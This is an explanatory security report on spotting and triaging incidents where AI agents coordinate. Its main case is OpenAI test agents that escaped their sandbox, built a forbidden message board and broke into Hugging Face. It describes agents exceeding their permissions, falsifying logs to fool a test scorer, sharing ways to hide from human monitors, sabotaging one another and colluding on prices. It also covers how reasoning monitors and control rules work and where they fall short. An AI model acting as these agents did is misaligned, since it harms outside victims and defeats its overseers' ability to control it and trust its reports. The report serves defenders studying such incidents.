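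The order and pace of attacks have remained recognisable across several groups while lower-level traces expired, as the pyramid of pain would predict. But the evidence for lasting habits covers only about four months, from August to November 2026, and comes from attacks that somebody noticed, so it would miss a quieter campaign. Google and the British centre expect future frameworks to be harder to detect.

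Some habits will probably disappear sooner than others. A developer can easily change a telltale file name, so a rule based on one needs an early review date. Working in rapid bursts is harder to give up, because slowing down loses much of the benefit of using agents and gives defenders more time to respond. Rules based on behaviour, such as an alert when someone tests a new credential on many services within seconds, should therefore last longer. They also have to work quickly. In one case Microsoft investigated, an agent went from searching GitHub for leaked secrets to stealing data in five minutes, which is less time than many security teams take to open an alert.

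## From scattered alerts to a confirmed incident

Most security teams receive more alerts than they can investigate, so they triage them, sorting them by how likely and how serious they are. Triage is hardest when attacks are rare, because even an accurate detector then produces mostly false alarms. A correct alarm does not always stop an attack. OpenAI's monitoring flagged its agents two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the staff who investigated let the agents continue.

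### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's monitoring system groups related events into 10,000 clusters a day, and one of them is an attack. A network detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless clusters. On an average day, it flags 0.95 attacks and about 100 harmless clusters, so under 1% of its alarms are for real attacks.

The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

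Here p is the share of clusters that are attacks, s is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate. When attacks are this rare, raising s hardly increases the share of alerts that are real attacks. With a false positive rate of 1%, that share would be only 1% even if the detector caught every attack. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 9%.

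A company can also require a second signal before it investigates. Suppose a separate detector looks for unusual use of credentials, catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless clusters. If the two detectors' errors are independent, an average of 0.76 attacks and one harmless cluster a day will trigger both, so about 43% of the joint alarms are real attacks. At 15 minutes per alarm, the daily work falls from 25 hours to less than half an hour, but the team misses about one attack in four instead of one in twenty.

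### When detectors make the same mistakes

The improvement depends on the detectors raising false alarms on different clusters, but they often raise them on the same ones. A scheduled data migration, for example, may set off both detectors by opening unusual connections and using a rarely used account. If the credential detector also flags 30% of the clusters that the network detector wrongly flagged, about 30 joint false alarms remain each day.

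| What the team investigates | Attacks caught | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alarms | 95% | 100 | 0.9% |
| Joint alarms, independent mistakes | 76% | 1 | 43% |
| Joint alarms, 30% overlap in mistakes | 76% | 30 | 2.5% |

If the detectors' mistakes are independent, an alarm from the credential detector multiplies the odds of an attack by 80, because it is 80 times as common in attacks as in harmless clusters. With the overlap, the same alarm multiplies the odds by only 2.7 (80% divided by 30%). A team can measure the overlap by running the credential detector on network alarms that analysts have already investigated and dismissed.

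Two detectors can also miss the same attacks. If both react to speed, a slow intruder may get past both, and adding a third that reacts to speed won't help.

Some signals are reliable enough to act on alone. Suppose a decoy credential catches only 20% of attacks, but just one harmless cluster in a million ever touches it. About 95% of its alarms would be right, so a team should respond to them without waiting for confirmation. The team would still need its other detectors to catch the remaining attacks.

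Agents make false alarms more likely to coincide, because thousands of copies doing the same job can set off the same detectors for the same harmless reason. The problem is worst in cybersecurity tests, where agents are assigned to attack something.

### OpenAI's early warnings

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking such a test, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the improvised message board joined the attack.

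The table follows OpenAI's technical report, except for what Hugging Face noticed.

| Date (2026) | What people or monitoring tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network | Responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
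| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal software repository | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, took the repository offline and replaced it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's systems connected several warning signs | Hugging Face removed the intruder and replaced credentials |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI learned of the breach from Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
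| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with the software repository | OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | The two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to explain. The responders had found that the agents were using the software repository as a message board and as a route to other machines, and neither use was part of the test. A network scan alone could easily look like part of the test, since the agents were supposed to be hacking. The responders had detected the problem and identified its source, but they seem to have misjudged how serious it was.

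OpenAI has not published the reasoning of the staff involved, and *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* rightly criticises the technical report for this omission. Without an account of what the on-call staff knew and what authority they had, other companies can't tell whether to change their training, rules or staffing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the same decision but does not explain it further.

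On 5 July, OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a compromised server. It fixed the weakness, removed the shared credential, and told the software's developer about the flaw. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detection and response were not yet aware of the message board or its significance. Yet its responders had identified a message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen one in May. Nobody seems to have combined the three findings, which together would have shown that agents kept finding each other, kept getting online and had now taken over a server.

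The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends. That may be a coincidence, but weekend on-call staff usually have fewer specialists to consult, and assessing these alerts required people who understood both network security and model behaviour.

The agents may have been detectable even earlier. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes evidence from the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller that OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers from 13 May. Two outside experts agreed with the attribution. The researchers found no sign that this probing led to a breach. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching it could have prevented the July attack. This is plausible but hard to establish, because OpenAI did not stop the agents when it caught them in June.

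### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face has not published which signals its AI-assisted triage system connected, or how many false alarms the system normally produces, so other companies can't estimate how well the same method would work for them.

The system did not stop the attack quickly. Agents first extracted secrets from a production server early on Saturday 11 July and remained active until Monday. Hugging Face's disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which probably means Monday. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on "any day of the week". The change suggests that warning signs may have appeared over the weekend without reaching anyone, though Hugging Face does not say so.

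Ordinary security rules might have caught parts of the attack. Elastic matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules it already sold. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but the individual steps were familiar. However, a rule that matches an attack in hindsight may also match a lot of normal work, and Elastic has an interest in showing that its product would have helped.

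### Linking the two investigations

OpenAI and Hugging Face were each investigating part of the same incident. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it but not which model was involved or who was running it. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal server but did not know that they had also broken into another company.

Alerts from two companies can together be very strong evidence of an incident, because their false alarms have different causes. A test that went wrong at OpenAI would not normally set off alarms at Hugging Face. But someone has to compare the two companies' records. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July and asked about its own data. Hugging Face's public disclosure contained no addresses, hostnames or account names that OpenAI could have searched for in its logs.

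The match on 20 July was based on four details that appeared in both investigations: two credentials, a hostname and a storage account. The credentials alone only suggested a link, because unrelated thieves can hold the same leaked credential, but all four details were very unlikely to match by coincidence.

#### Conflicting dates

Early accounts disagree about parts of this sequence. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, Reuters, 24 July) reported that the companies first communicated about the breach around 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) drew on an OpenAI conference talk and dated OpenAI's first enquiry to 16 July. The later, more detailed technical report dates the enquiry to 17 July and the first discussion of OpenAI's agents to 20 July. Both earlier accounts are therefore close, but they describe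 different conversations.

Accounts also differ on when the attack began. Satter and colleagues' sources said that an agent first tried to leave its test environment around 9 July. OpenAI's event log shows that agents first reached the public internet in May and were back on it just after midnight UTC on 8 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations on another company's systems. For the intrusion into Hugging Face itself, the best date is 11 July, when a production server first exposed its secrets.

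By that measure, OpenAI took nine days to learn what its agents had done. Hugging Face had shut them out a week earlier.

### Reconstructing the attack from logs

After confirming an incident, a team has to find out what the intruder touched. Hugging Face grouped the roughly 17,600 actions it had recovered into about 6,280 clusters, averaging just under three actions each, according to the summary that Schneier on Security quotes.

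The actions were unevenly spread over time. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that 28% came on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had reached Hugging Face's production servers. Another 7,677 came on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute. An analyst who spent five minutes on each cluster would need over 500 hours, or about 13 working weeks, to read them all.

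Hugging Face says in its disclosure that it used language model agents to read the whole action log, rebuild the timeline, list indicators and the credentials involved, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company reports that this took hours instead of the days it would normally take.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which it reached through their providers' interfaces. The analysis involved sending these models large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives the technical account of the investigation.

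METR's investigators had the same problem inside OpenAI. Filters interfered with their work until OpenAI gave them a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model without the cybersecurity filters. A small company in the middle of an attack can't count on getting such an exception, so Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. The test should include real attack logs, since a model that handles ordinary security questions may still refuse to analyse them.

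Hugging Face has not published an error rate for its models' analysis, but METR's experience with a similar method gives some idea of what can go wrong.

### How METR and Redwood Research investigated

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked from the agents' transcripts and a copy of the message board. The copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The entries made up about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

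#### Testing whether the records were complete

On their first two visits to OpenAI, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, they picked messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they found the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

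OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators tried to trace 100 random messages. They found the exact action that produced 93, identified the likely agent for another six and could not attribute one. METR concludes that the agents in its data wrote well over 95% of the messages. The sample supports a slightly weaker claim, because a result of 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true figure of about 95%.

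Other investigators could easily copy this test. Records chosen because they looked suspicious may leave out most of an incident, and tracing a random sample quickly reveals the gap.

Some records were still missing. Many transcripts lacked short periods of activity, often because an agent's working environment had been reset, so METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Agents also exchanged some messages outside the board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the software repository and the earlier messages disappeared.

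The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the real time, then checked the method by hiding known times and predicting them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to come close together, so this check provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without any.

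#### Classification by language models

The investigators spent about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free, to have GPT-5.6 Sol read most of this material. They ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or helping other agents. The model explained each relevant passage and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up their findings.

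The results ran to over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from some searches. They also found that one agent had left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which nobody noticed for some time, and that another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the records that agents had falsified.

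The choice of model was a further weakness. The investigators analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. METR noticed no outright lies but was not confident that it would have detected them. Running another company's model on a sample of the same transcripts would have helped measure this bias.

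These problems affect some conclusions more than others. Message counts are fairly reliable because they come from simple searches. The figure of 700 attackers depends on a model's judgement of what counted as taking part. Claims about how well the agents coordinated are the least certain, because METR suspected that the model made the agents' work sound more impressive than it was.

#### How quickly agents joined

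METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined the attack. Participation was about 20% until early on 11 July, when one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose rapidly. Some agents may have taken part only briefly.

The 90% applies to agents that were already using a forbidden message board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents for these tests, so at most about 6% posted there. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many agents would join an attack if someone invited them.

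Defenders may have little time to act. An agent posted the first message on the main board around 23:00 UTC on 8 July, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The first secrets leaked from Hugging Face's server about two days later. Anyone watching the board would have had those two days to act, but after the first success most of the board's users switched to the new target within hours.

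No agent raised the alarm either. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a few that refused to take part. METR searched for agents that thought of warning a human and found between three and six, but none of them gave a warning.

The tasks offered another clue. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI could have used this to decide which runs to check first, without reading any messages.

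### When to stop a run

Pausing a run costs money and delays research, so a company needs a rule for when an alert justifies it. If a pause costs $10,000 and an attack that nobody stops costs $1 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 1%.

Just under 1% of alarms from the network detector described earlier are correct. Pausing for every alarm would cost about $1.01 million a day and prevent an average of $950,000 in damage, a small net loss. If the company paused only when two independent detectors agreed, it would spend about $18,000 a day and prevent $760,000 in damage, although more than half of the pauses would still be unnecessary. Better triage therefore makes it affordable to stop runs while the evidence is still uncertain.

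#### OpenAI's new rules

No monitor of model reasoning was running during the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI now requires one whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests, and whenever its more capable Astra models use tools for any purpose.

OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on tools that would stop a test automatically if nobody answers. It is adding decoys and writing down who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

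Under the new pause rule, a run with a severe alert continues only if somebody can show that the alert is wrong. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody judged that it had to stop. The responders could not have shown that the alert was wrong, since they had confirmed what the agents were doing. But the rule would have helped only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. Its example of a severe alert is a violation of a critical security boundary, and a scan inside the research network might not have qualified.

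The events of 19 July show how much a faster decision could matter. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained control of a computing cluster. A pause at 12:33, 30 minutes after the alert, would have come more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

Even an hour from detection to pause may be too long for some attacks. The ARTEX agent that Microsoft investigated stole data within five minutes. An hour would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face agents, which took about eleven and a half hours to get from the first disclosed secrets to running their own commands on a server.

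OpenAI later added classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every token. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the classifiers increase computing use by roughly 20% and that the company requires them for its most capable training runs. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks to strengthen its defences, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*.

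#### Evidence that the rules work

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of this incident. That estimate is the main evidence for the monitoring, but it is a poor guide to other incidents because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from this one. In preliminary experiments on the same incident, OpenAI also found that another safeguard, in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it tested.

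OpenAI has not published a false positive rate for either system. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that spotting a problem in one transcript is different from raising useful alerts across millions, and concludes that monitoring a model's reasoning offers little practical protection. The objection is sound, because if a monitor wrongly flagged one run in a thousand, a million runs would produce 1,000 false alarms, and reviewing each for half an hour would take 500 hours. But the conclusion goes too far. Hundreds of agents in this incident wrote openly about what they were doing at the same time, so a monitor that compared runs would have had many related signals to combine.

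Future agents may write less openly. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that evidence published with OpenAI's Astra model should already reduce confidence in monitors that read the model's reasoning. If that is right, OpenAI's response depends on a signal that is getting weaker. The classifiers that read internal activity could help, but only if they catch cases that the reasoning monitors miss.

OpenAI's search of its own past records also seems to have been incomplete. Wiedermann-Moeller found the May probing of Hugging Face after OpenAI had published its technical report. OpenAI says it had disclosed the events of 13 May, but researchers told Reuters the activity went beyond what the report describes, and OpenAI privately notified Hugging Face of the new findings. This gives outsiders a reason to want a test that OpenAI did not design, though it happened before the new rules and so is not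 evidence that they have failed. One option is to stage an incident at a time the people on call do not know in advance, and measure how often the monitors catch it, how long staff take to pause a run, and how many ordinary runs they stop by mistake.

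## Telling harmless coordination from an attack

After a team decides whether to pause a run, it still has to work out what the agents were doing and why. The possible answers fall into four classes.

### Four classes

| Class | Did the operator set up the coordination? | Is there harm? | Did a person want the harm? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination by design | Yes | No | No | Agents that OpenAI set to work together on a mathematics problem |
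| Unplanned but harmless coordination | No | No | No | Agents that settle on a shared way of naming files |
| Harmful coordination that no person intended | Sometimes | Yes | No | The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face |
| Attack by people or through hijacked agents | Sometimes | Yes, or an attempt | Yes | The GTG-1002 espionage campaign |

The mathematics project shows how large authorised coordination can be. Fetterman reports that about 10,000 agents worked simultaneously over 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A detector based only on the number of cooperating agents would have flagged the project.

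Harm includes breaking into systems, exposing data, obstructing other people's work and invalidating test results. Hijacked agents count as attacks because whoever wrote the hostile text intended the result, even though the agents' owner did not.

An incident can move from one class to another. The first lists of links on DseWiki did little harm, but within a month agents were working around the moderator's deletions. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, some posts also described possible attacks on the wiki itself. The coordination had become harmful, though no person seems to have intended it. If an outsider had then posted instructions and the agents had obeyed them, the incident would have become an attack through hijacked agents. Analysts should therefore record when each classification applies.

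### Conventions without a leader

Agents can agree on a way of doing things without anyone organising them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances*, 2025). In each game, two agents picked at random each chose a letter from the same ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its last five games, and its instructions did not mention a wider population.

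Populations of 24 agents settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and within 15 rounds with three of them. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, at about the same speed. The agents had a reason to match their partners, but nobody rewarded them for agreement across the whole group.

A shared vocabulary or naming style is therefore weak evidence that someone is in charge. METR found a similar example on the OpenAI agents' message board, where one agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently came up with the same idea independently, and this time it spread.

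Testing agents individually would not have predicted which letter won the naming game. In a version with two letters, Q and M, agents using Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, statistically indistinguishable from chance. By their third game they chose it 56.3% of the time, and populations tended to adopt M.

An attacker could exploit a convention. Ashery and colleagues took populations that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. The share of such agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% figure comes from populations of 48, where one agent was enough. But populations using Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any such agents, so a sudden change of convention does not prove that somebody steered it.

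These experiments used older models, random pairings and meaningless letters. They show that agreement can arise without a plan, but the 2% and 67% thresholds may not apply to agents doing real work.

### Attacks during office work

Unplanned behaviour can also be harmful. In March 2026 the AI security company Irregular published *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, which describes three tests of agents doing routine jobs on a fictional company's simulated network.

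In one case, a user asked for a fact that appeared only in a restricted document. A lead agent passed the request to an analyst agent, which replied that it did not have access. The lead agent was instructed not to take no for an answer and to have its subordinates work creatively around obstacles. It kept demanding further attempts, and in some runs the analyst broke into the document system. No person had asked for an attack, and the agents' instructions did not mention security.

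The other two tests began with a malicious user. One user asked a backup agent to download a file that was malware, and in one run the agent turned off the server's antivirus software to do so. The other asked two agents to publish a post containing a password and falsely claimed that management had approved it. The agents usually refused, but in some runs one persuaded the other and they got the password past a security filter.

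Only the restricted-document test is a clear case of harm that no person intended. In the other two, a person wanted the harm and the agents worked out how to cause it. Those two tests belong with attacks, although Irregular presents all three as emergent behaviour. Irregular reports offensive actions in "a meaningful fraction of runs" but gives no rates, so the tests show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

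### Sabotage between agents with conflicting tasks

Agents may also harm one another because people have given them incompatible jobs. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The agents did not know about one another at first. With every model tested, they soon assumed the others were obstructing them deliberately and began to sabotage one another. They disabled accounts, stopped each other's programs and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

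Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, and each run lasted up to four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent forced the others out or never reached a settlement. Some Mythos 5 agents locked the others out before making peace, so a truce does not mean that the whole run was peaceful.

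This would have looked to whoever ran the server like an intruder using valid accounts. The actual cause was three ordinary instructions that could not all be carried out. The agents were coordinating in the broad sense that they adjusted their actions to one another, but they had no shared aim.

### Seven signals

An analyst can use several signals to tell the classes apart, but each can mislead.

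#### Who gave the instruction

In the GTG-1002 campaign, a person chose the targets. By contrast, METR found that the OpenAI agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness in an assigned program. If investigators can see the instructions, comparing them is therefore enough to tell a directed attack from one that nobody ordered.

The immediate source of an instruction can be misleading. One agent on OpenAI's message board sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the total while it was active, and recipients often passed parts of them on to other agents. From outside, this could look like a chain of command with a person at the top. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes its training contributed to this pattern, because it had taught agents to work under a coordinating agent.

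An analyst has to trace an instruction to its origin. In Irregular's restricted-document test, the person only asked a question, and the lead agent gave the order to break in.

#### Whether the agents crossed an authorised boundary

Anthropic set 45 agents to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Their activity would have resembled preparation for an attack, but it was their assigned task. One of the agents attacking Hugging Face, however, noted in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server. An analyst can tell these two cases apart by checking what the operator allowed.

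Checking whether agents crossed a boundary does not separate an accident from an attack, since either can cross one. It also misses harm that agents do with permitted actions. In another Anthropic experiment, between three and eight agents competed as sellers with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. Real customers would have paid more, although no agent had opened anything it was not allowed to.

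People sometimes disagree about what agents are allowed to do. DseWiki let anyone edit its pages, but OpenAI had intended its agents only to read the web. Someone who checked only the wiki's settings could therefore conclude that the agents' edits were allowed.

#### Concealment, and from whom

METR found that the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to fool an automated test scorer, whereas human intruders usually try to hide from the people defending a system. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their own records, and in the cases METR saw, their stated reason was always to trick the scorer. The agents often considered how to avoid automated security checks, but rarely how to avoid being noticed by people. This behaviour fits cheating on a test better than espionage.

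An outside target usually can't see the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face's records contained a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, which a human intruder might also have left. The pattern also may not hold for other groups of agents. Fortune (2026) reports that agents on DseWiki shared tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Concealment is good evidence that something is wrong, but it points to a human attacker only if the analyst can rule out other reasons for hiding.

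#### Persistence after removal

An agent on DseWiki named a backup page to outlast the moderator's deletions. It was working against the people who ran the site, which is a good reason to stop calling the coordination harmless.

However, an apparently persistent group may be several groups that had the same idea. METR found that the agent that started the main replacement for OpenAI's deleted message board did not know about another board that had already been active for about five hours. Anderson treats the board's return as an example of how clearing out swarms favours the persistent ones. But agents may have reinvented the board independently, which would call for a different remedy. Blocking the old participants would achieve little if any new agent with the same problem would build another board.

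#### Sudden convergence on an outside target

On 11 July, hundreds of OpenAI agents targeted Hugging Face, which was not part of their assigned tasks. This made their convergence much more worrying than, for example, 45 agents examining the projects on their list.

Copies of one model also converge on the same behaviour without influencing each other. In an Anthropic experiment where agents built a game, 18 of 30 agents that started together chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another, agents sharing a job queue with limited capacity began sending requests 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The agents were only trying to get their own jobs done, but if the queue had belonged to an outside company, its staff might reasonably have suspected a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a system to make it unusable.

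#### Timing

Pauses in agents' activity can show where a person is making decisions, as when a GTG-1002 operator reviewed the agents' findings and approved a break-in. If a group of agents pauses before each serious escalation, the analyst should look for someone reviewing the work.

Pauses can also come from a test's timetable, as they probably did on DseWiki, or from a default schedule, as on Moltbook. Agents may even stop together for reasons unrelated to their activity. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators. METR thinks an external process probably ended the runs, but does not know why. An observer might have concluded instead that someone had called off the operation.

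#### Response to an order to stop

Operators can test for an outside attacker by ordering their own agents to stop. If the agents comply, the operator probably still controls them, which makes an outside attacker less likely. No incident described so far includes a clean test of this. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's sabotage experiment, in which agents that recognised the conflict between their instructions often stopped, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to intervene. Agents working for an attacker would have less reason to do so.

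Obedience to other agents can look like obedience to people. The OpenAI agents developed their own commands, including HOLD, VETO and STOP. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first complied. But both belonged to a group that was breaking into other systems. The commands were also unreliable. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead.

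An analyst should check what agents do after a stop order, because an agent may acknowledge the order and carry on. If a human attacker seems likely, the team should cut off access before sending any order, since the order could warn the attacker.

### A procedure with two judgements

A team has to judge how urgently to contain the activity and who or what caused it. The first judgement may be needed within minutes, while the second can take weeks. Keeping them separate also prevents the common mistake of leaving agents running because the most likely explanation is harmless.

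Suppose an analyst thinks some activity has a 60% chance of being harmless, a 25% chance of causing unintended harm and a 15% chance of being an attack. The decision to contain it depends on the combined 40% chance of harm, so a short block may be worthwhile even though the activity is probably harmless.

The procedure is:

1. Copy the logs, messages and files that containment might destroy. If this would take more than a few minutes, contain the activity first.
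2. Work out what the agents could reach or damage before the next review, and whether anyone could undo the damage. This sets the urgency.
3. Contain the activity in proportion, for example by blocking uploads, withdrawing credentials or stopping the run.
4. Ask the operator and the owner of each affected resource what they authorised. If the activity stayed within those limits and did no harm, class it as coordination by design.
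5. Test whether the agents influenced one another or only reacted to the same thing. If they only reacted to the same thing, they were not coordinating, though the activity may still need containing.
6. Look for harm to the operator, to outsiders and to the reliability of any test. If there is none, class the coordination as unplanned but harmless.
7. Trace the harmful actions back to their first cause. If a person wanted the harm or hostile text led to it, class the incident as an attack. If the agents chose the actions while pursuing an ordinary task, class it as harm that no person intended.
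8. Record the class, the time, the confidence level and the evidence that would change the verdict. Return to step 2 whenever important new evidence arrives.

Low confidence means that another class is about as likely as the chosen one. Moderate confidence means that the chosen class is clearly the most likely, but a plausible discovery could change the verdict. High confidence means that only surprising evidence would change it.

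The authorised boundary matters in step 4, and convergence and timing help with step 5. The source of the instruction, the concealment and the response to a stop order matter mainly in step 7. Persistence helps in judging urgency as well as cause, because agents that return after deletion may need stronger containment whatever the cause.

### An ambiguous example

In a hypothetical example, a company runs 300 coding agents that can use the public web. At 02:00 a monitor reports that 40 of them are uploading compressed files to the same text-sharing site, though none of their tasks mentions the site.

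| Time | What the team learns | Urgency | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The files are public, and nobody yet knows what they contain | High, because they may hold customer data | Undetermined |
| 03:00 | The files hold test results. Of the 40 agents, 31 downloaded another agent's file and skipped the matching work. No developer set this up | Low, while uploads are blocked | Unplanned but harmless, moderate confidence |
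| 04:00 | Twelve agents have moved to a second site, and one file there contains a password for the company's code | High, because anyone can read the password | Harm that no person intended, moderate confidence |
| 09:00 | The first agent to upload anything had just read a page in a public software package that recommended saving work on the first site | High, because other agents may have read the page | Unintended harm or hijacking, low confidence |

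At 02:10 the team copies the files and blocks uploads to the site before it knows the cause. By 03:00 it has good evidence that the agents are influencing one another, because they downloaded each other's files and then changed what they did. At 04:00 the team replaces the password and stops the 12 agents. The agents' move to a second site suggests that they treated the block as an obstacle, but it doesn't show that anyone directed them.

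At 09:00 the team knows more but is less certain about the cause. The page might be ordinary advice for human programmers or a prompt injection. If the advice is eight years old and nobody outside the company has downloaded the files, the team can go back to judging, with high confidence, that the harm was unintended. If a new account added the page two days ago and addressed it to AI agents, hijacking becomes much more likely.

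The download records would also help, but less than they might seem to. Suppose the team puts the chance of hijacking at 20%. Logs from the second site then show that an outsider downloaded the password file within five minutes. The team estimates an 80% chance of this if someone had planned the leak and a 10% chance otherwise, since automated programs constantly search public sites for passwords. The chance of hijacking rises to 67%:

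0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

That supports moderate confidence at most. Even if the outsider used the password before the team replaced it, they could be an opportunistic thief with no connection to the page. A person would then have carried out a real attack using a leak that no person intended. The team should record the leak and the break-in separately, with a confidence level for each.

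Even if the page turns out to be hostile, the team won't know who wrote it. The team could be highly confident that someone hijacked the agents but have low confidence about who did it.

### The dispute over intent

Fetterman, writing for Cisco Talos, calls the OpenAI swarm's activity "not a malicious intrusion". Irregular uses the term "agentic threat actor" for an agent that decides to take significant offensive action against its owner without anyone directing it to. They differ on whether an agent must have a hostile purpose before defenders treat it as an attacker. Irregular published its report before the OpenAI incidents became public, so the two are not discussing the same agents.

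METR's evidence partly supports each side. One of the many agents that knew the attack was outside their task reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR also describes the code change with the misleading description as "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive". But most of the agents seem to have wanted information about the test scorer. The agent that had led much of the cheating effort appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face when others found no connection between the company's systems and the agent's task. This is only weak evidence of its purpose, because its run ended soon afterwards.

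Fetterman is therefore probably right that the agents did not set out to hurt Hugging Face, but it would be wrong to conclude that they did not know they were exceeding their permission.

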